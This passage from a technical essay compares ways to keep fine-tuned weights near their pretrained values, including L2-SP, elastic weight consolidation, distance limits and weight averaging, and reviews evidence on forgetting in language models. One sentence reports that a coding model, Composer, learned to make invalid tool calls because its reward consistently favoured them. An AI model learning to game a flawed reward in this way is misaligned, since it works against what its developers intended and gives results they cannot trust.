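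For a language model, the assumption of bounded inputs is easier to accept than that of a convex loss. Training only the last layer satisfies the convexity assumption too, because the usual prediction loss is convex in the output weights when the features are fixed. The regret bound is still weak at this scale. With 621 million weights of typical size 0.02, the set of allowed weights needs a diameter of about 1,000. If no gradient is longer than 1, guaranteeing an average regret below 0.1 takes 225 million updates. A system that learned after every token could make that many, but one that updated every five hours would need about 130,000 years.

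A small average regret still allows rare disasters. An average excess loss of 0.1 over a million answers could come entirely from a thousand answers that each have an excess loss of 100. The falling learning rate is also a problem for a system that must keep adapting. After 10,000 steps the rate is 1% of its initial value, so the learner responds far more slowly to a new change. Gibson and Acharya observe that methods with optimal regret must, directly or indirectly, learn more slowly as time passes. Adaptive control instead scales its learning rate by the current size of the regressor, and the rate need not fall over time.

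Composer also differs from ordinary online prediction because its current version influences the data for the next one. Regret compares the learner with fixed weights on the losses that actually occurred, and leaves out the different interactions those weights would have produced. For example, if Composer asks questions instead of attempting risky edits, the record contains few failed edits, and the best weights for that record may be no better at editing.

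## Anchoring fine-tuned weights to their pretrained values

Leakage carries over to large models even though most of the assumptions behind the stability proofs do not. Leakage towards a prior guess θ0 adds −σΓ(θ̂ − θ0) to the adaptive law. Now let θ0 be the weights of a pretrained model, and L the loss on new data. A developer who wants to fine-tune the model without moving it far can minimize L(θ) + (κ/2)‖θ − θ0‖². With learning rate η, each step of gradient descent then changes the weights by

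−η∇L(θ) − ηκ(θ − θ0).

The last term is the leakage term, with η in place of Γ and κ in place of σ. In ordinary weight decay, the last term is −ηκθ, which corresponds to the original sigma-modification and pulls the weights towards zero, away from their pretrained values.

The penalty matches leakage exactly only under plain gradient descent. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam also rescales the pull toward the pretrained values, so an exact counterpart of leakage has to apply that pull in a separate step.

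### The quadratic case

Along one direction in weight space, the new loss near its minimum θ* is roughly (λ/2)(θ − θ*)². The curvature λ measures how much the new data reveal about that direction. The penalized loss is lowest where

λ(θ − θ*) + κ(θ − θ0) = 0, so θ = (λθ* + κθ0)/(λ + κ).

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) derive this result for many weights at once in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*. It holds along each eigenvector of the matrix of second derivatives. The table shows the final value of the weights along three of these directions when θ0 = 1, θ* = 2 and κ = 0.1.

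| Curvature λ | No penalty | Weight decay | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.02 | 1.01 |

With anchoring, the first direction moves 91% of the way to the new optimum and the last moves 1%. Weight decay almost erases the pretrained value in the last direction, although the new data give little reason to change it.

A short run may not reach these final values. With η = 0.0001, gradient descent without a penalty needs about 10 million steps to cover most of the distance in the last direction. Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as an anchor.

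Strong evidence moves the weights away from their anchor even if the evidence is wrong. Composer learned to make invalid tool calls because Cursor's reward consistently favoured them, and a weak anchor would have changed little. Reducing a change by 90% in a direction with curvature λ = 1 requires an anchor strength of κ = 9, which also reduces every useful change with the same curvature by 90%.

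### Early results on images

Li and colleagues called the penalty L2-SP, for "starting point". They fine-tuned image classifiers, pretrained to recognize either objects or scenes, on four smaller sets of images. Accuracy on the new images was 1.1 to 4.6 percentage points higher with L2-SP than with weight decay. On the original task, accuracy fell by 3.6 to 5.3 points with L2-SP and by 14.1 to 24.1 with weight decay.

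Part of this advantage may come from removing the pull towards zero, because that pull can do harm by itself. In an image experiment in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), adding such a pull during fine-tuning increased forgetting. According to the paper, this probably happened because each stage of fine-tuning used only part of the image, so the easiest way to shrink the weights was to degrade the rest.

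An anchor helps only if the pretrained weights are close to a good solution. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found that L2-SP performed worse than weight decay on images chosen to differ strongly from the pretraining data.

### Elastic weight consolidation

L2-SP pulls equally hard on every weight, whether or not the old task depends on it. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which uses the penalty

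(κ/2) Σ F_i(θ_i − θ0,i)².

F_i is the Fisher information of weight i on the old task, which is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the model's output with respect to that weight. In the quadratic case, κF replaces κ, so EWC balances the curvature of the new loss against that of the old one. With κ = 0.1 and λ = 1, a weight with F = 100 moves 9% of the way to the new optimum, while a weight with F = 0 moves all the way.

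Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. A uniform penalty preserved much of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. EWC let it learn both. They also trained agents on ten Atari games, where human-level play earned the maximum score of 1 per game. Without EWC, the total score stayed below 1, but with it the agents learned several games.

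EWC's weighting assumes that the pretrained weights lie near a minimum of the old loss and that the loss is roughly quadratic around them. It also ignores interactions between weights. Suppose the old task depends only on the sum of 1,000 weights. Raising them all by the same amount increases the old loss a thousand times as much as EWC estimates. EWC also penalizes raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount, even though this leaves the sum, and therefore the old loss, unchanged.

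Computing F requires old data and some care. Van de Ven (2025) points out in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* that popular software squares the gradient of a whole batch instead of each example's gradient. On five image tasks learned in sequence, final accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 83.4% with the batch shortcut and 84.9% with the exact calculation. The exact calculation still gave 84.6% with only 500 examples. On an easier set of tasks, the best penalty strengths for the two calculations differed by orders of magnitude, so a value of κ from one paper may be useless in another.

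*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) tested EWC on a transformer that processes images and text. After training on later tasks, the model had lost 90.66% of the accuracy it had gained on one earlier task. With the paper's corrected version of EWC, it lost 27.48% and learned new tasks about equally well.

### Hard limits and averages

Fine-tuning can keep the weights θ near their pretrained values θ0 by limiting the distance ‖θ − θ0‖ to at most R. If a step takes the weights farther than R from θ0, the optimizer moves them back to the nearest point within that distance. Gaudio and colleagues list this method, projected gradient descent, as the machine-learning equivalent of projection in adaptive control.

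In the example with three directions, the new optimum is 1.73 away from the pretrained weights. A distance limit of 2 therefore has no effect, and the weights eventually reach the optimum even in the direction with λ = 0.001. A limit of 1 leads to the same weights as a penalty with κ of about 0.12. The two methods differ more when the new data produce a large gradient. If the optimum is 100 away in a direction with λ = 1, a penalty with κ = 0.1 lets the weights move 91, whereas a limit of 1 stops them at 1.

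Another method is to fine-tune without a penalty and then average the old and new weights. If training has converged, an equal average puts all three directions at 1.5, halving each change no matter how strongly the data support it. Averaging works better after a short run, because the direction that the data barely support has hardly moved.

Averaging also assumes that weights between those of the two models work well. In a network with output w₂ tanh(w₁x), setting (w₁, w₂) to (1, 1) or (−1, −1) gives the same function, but the average of the two settings gives zero for every input. Such a sign reversal is unlikely in fine-tuning, because training starts from the pretrained weights, but it is possible.

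Regularization towards the initial weights instead pulls the network towards its random starting point from before any training, in order to preserve its ability to learn, or plasticity. Large weights are one cause of lost plasticity because they can produce large inputs to a unit. The slope of tanh at an input of 5, for example, is about 0.0002 of its slope at zero, so almost no gradient passes through the unit. Pulling the weights back restores the slope, but it also erodes pretrained knowledge wherever the new data do not support it. Anchoring to the pretrained weights avoids this erosion, but it cannot restore plasticity that the model lost in pretraining.

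### Language models

EWC has had mixed results on language models. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that EWC reduced forgetting but severely impaired learning of the new material. Using Fisher information to select the training data led to less forgetting and better learning than EWC, with less than half the forgetting of the next-best method.

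The outcome also depends on how the model was pretrained. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) pretrained a 60-million-weight model with a method that favours weights where the loss stays low if they change slightly. Fine-tuning this model on code or music with EWC gave a consistently better trade-off between learning and forgetting than standard pretraining did. This fits the quadratic picture, in which the same change in the weights raises the old loss less where that loss is flatter.

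Current tests compare EWC with replay, which mixes old data into the new. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), replayed data makes up 10% to 30% of the fine-tuning data, and EWC estimates F from 100 batches of general text. The penalty strengths are large, from 1,000 to 40,000, because F is not normalized.

Protecting a few weights can prevent much of the forgetting. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced it to the output weights of tokens that are missing from the new data. Adam takes a nearly full-sized step even for a weight with a tiny gradient, unless ε, a constant in the denominator of its update, is large compared with the gradient. Raising ε for the output layer alone prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, with models of 160 million to 12 billion weights, and did not impair learning. The eighth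 setting was unstable. Editing the affected weights after training recovered less than 5%, so the protection has to act during training.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how fine-tuning changes what a model learned in pretraining. In the main experiment, the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial grammar with six ways to expand each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three. The models soon stopped producing the deleted forms, but they continued to represent deleted and kept forms as equivalent for orders of magnitude longer.

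A consistent gradient caused the first change, and accumulated noise caused the second. Each Adam step moves a weight by about η, the learning rate. Over t steps, the weight moves ηt if the steps all point the same way, but only about η√t if their signs are random. The time a weight takes to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second, and the experiments showed both patterns.

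Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the loss of the representations, but the models stopped producing the deleted forms just as quickly. Strong enough weight decay made the representations disappear sooner.

With η = 0.0001 and no anchor, a weight that noise moves in random steps drifts about 0.022 in 50,000 steps, and the typical drift keeps growing. An anchor with κ = 0.1 limits the typical drift to √(η/2κ), also about 0.022, however long training lasts.

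A model can recover lost behaviour more easily if the underlying representations are preserved. Luo and colleagues also trained a transformer on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone without an anchor. It stopped producing French in fewer than 100 steps. The model recovered French immediately when they reintroduced it before the French representations had deteriorated, but relearning was much harder once they had.

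### Distance and behaviour

In control, the plant's equation connects the parameter error to the tracking error, so leakage helps bound the plant's state. Fine-tuning has no such equation. If the loss is never negative and training does not raise the penalized loss above its starting value, then

(κ/2)‖θ − θ0‖² ≤ L(θ0).

With a starting loss of 2 and κ = 0.1, the weights move a distance of at most 6.3. In the earlier example of 10 billion weights, the weight vector has a length of 2,000, so it changes by at most about 0.3%. This limit on the weights doesn't establish how much the model's answers change.

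Some evidence suggests that models forget less when they stay closer to their pretrained weights. *RAFT* (2026) compared its fine-tuning method with the standard one on SmolLM3-3B. Its method moved the weights an average relative distance of 0.0458 from their original values, compared with 0.0524 for the standard method, and the model kept more of its general abilities. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2-7B with Muon and with Adam. Muon changed the weights 5.6 to 7.4 times as much as Adam, measured by cosine distance, and caused more forgetting. In both cases the training method changed along with the distance, so neither comparison shows that distance caused the difference in forgetting.

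In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared several predictors of forgetting. They trained a small network to recognize clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting a curve fitted to each predictor explained.

| Measure of change | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 34% |
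| Fisher-weighted distance, as in EWC | 58% |
| Spectral norm of the weight changes | 58% |
| KL divergence from the original model's outputs on the new task | 96% |

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For small weight changes, the penalty in elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a Fisher-weighted distance between the old and new weights, approximates the KL divergence on the old task. But even this distance predicted forgetting much less well than the change in outputs did. Weight changes sometimes caused forgetting when they were small and none when they were large.

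One experiment shows why the size of a weight change is a poor guide to how much a model forgets. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tested its recall of old ones. In one run, the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages. Recall of old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones, then recovered as it learned them. In a second run, the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, and recall of old facts never recovered.

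They then removed the strongest single direction from each weight matrix's update. This restored most of the lost facts in both runs but made the model somewhat worse at recalling the new ones. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. They attribute this to the new facts all pushing the model towards the same region of answers, which hides the old facts without erasing them. If so, a uniform anchor is badly suited to preventing the collapse, because it resists least in the directions where the new data push the weights most consistently.

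Output changes are not a reliable substitute for weight distance either. In Shenfeld and colleagues' own language-model experiments, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, which means divergence explained about 27% of the variation. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), more divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting of instruction-following on another, though each of those correlations rests on only six results. The measure also compares outputs only on the new task's inputs, so it can miss changes in the model's answers to other questions.
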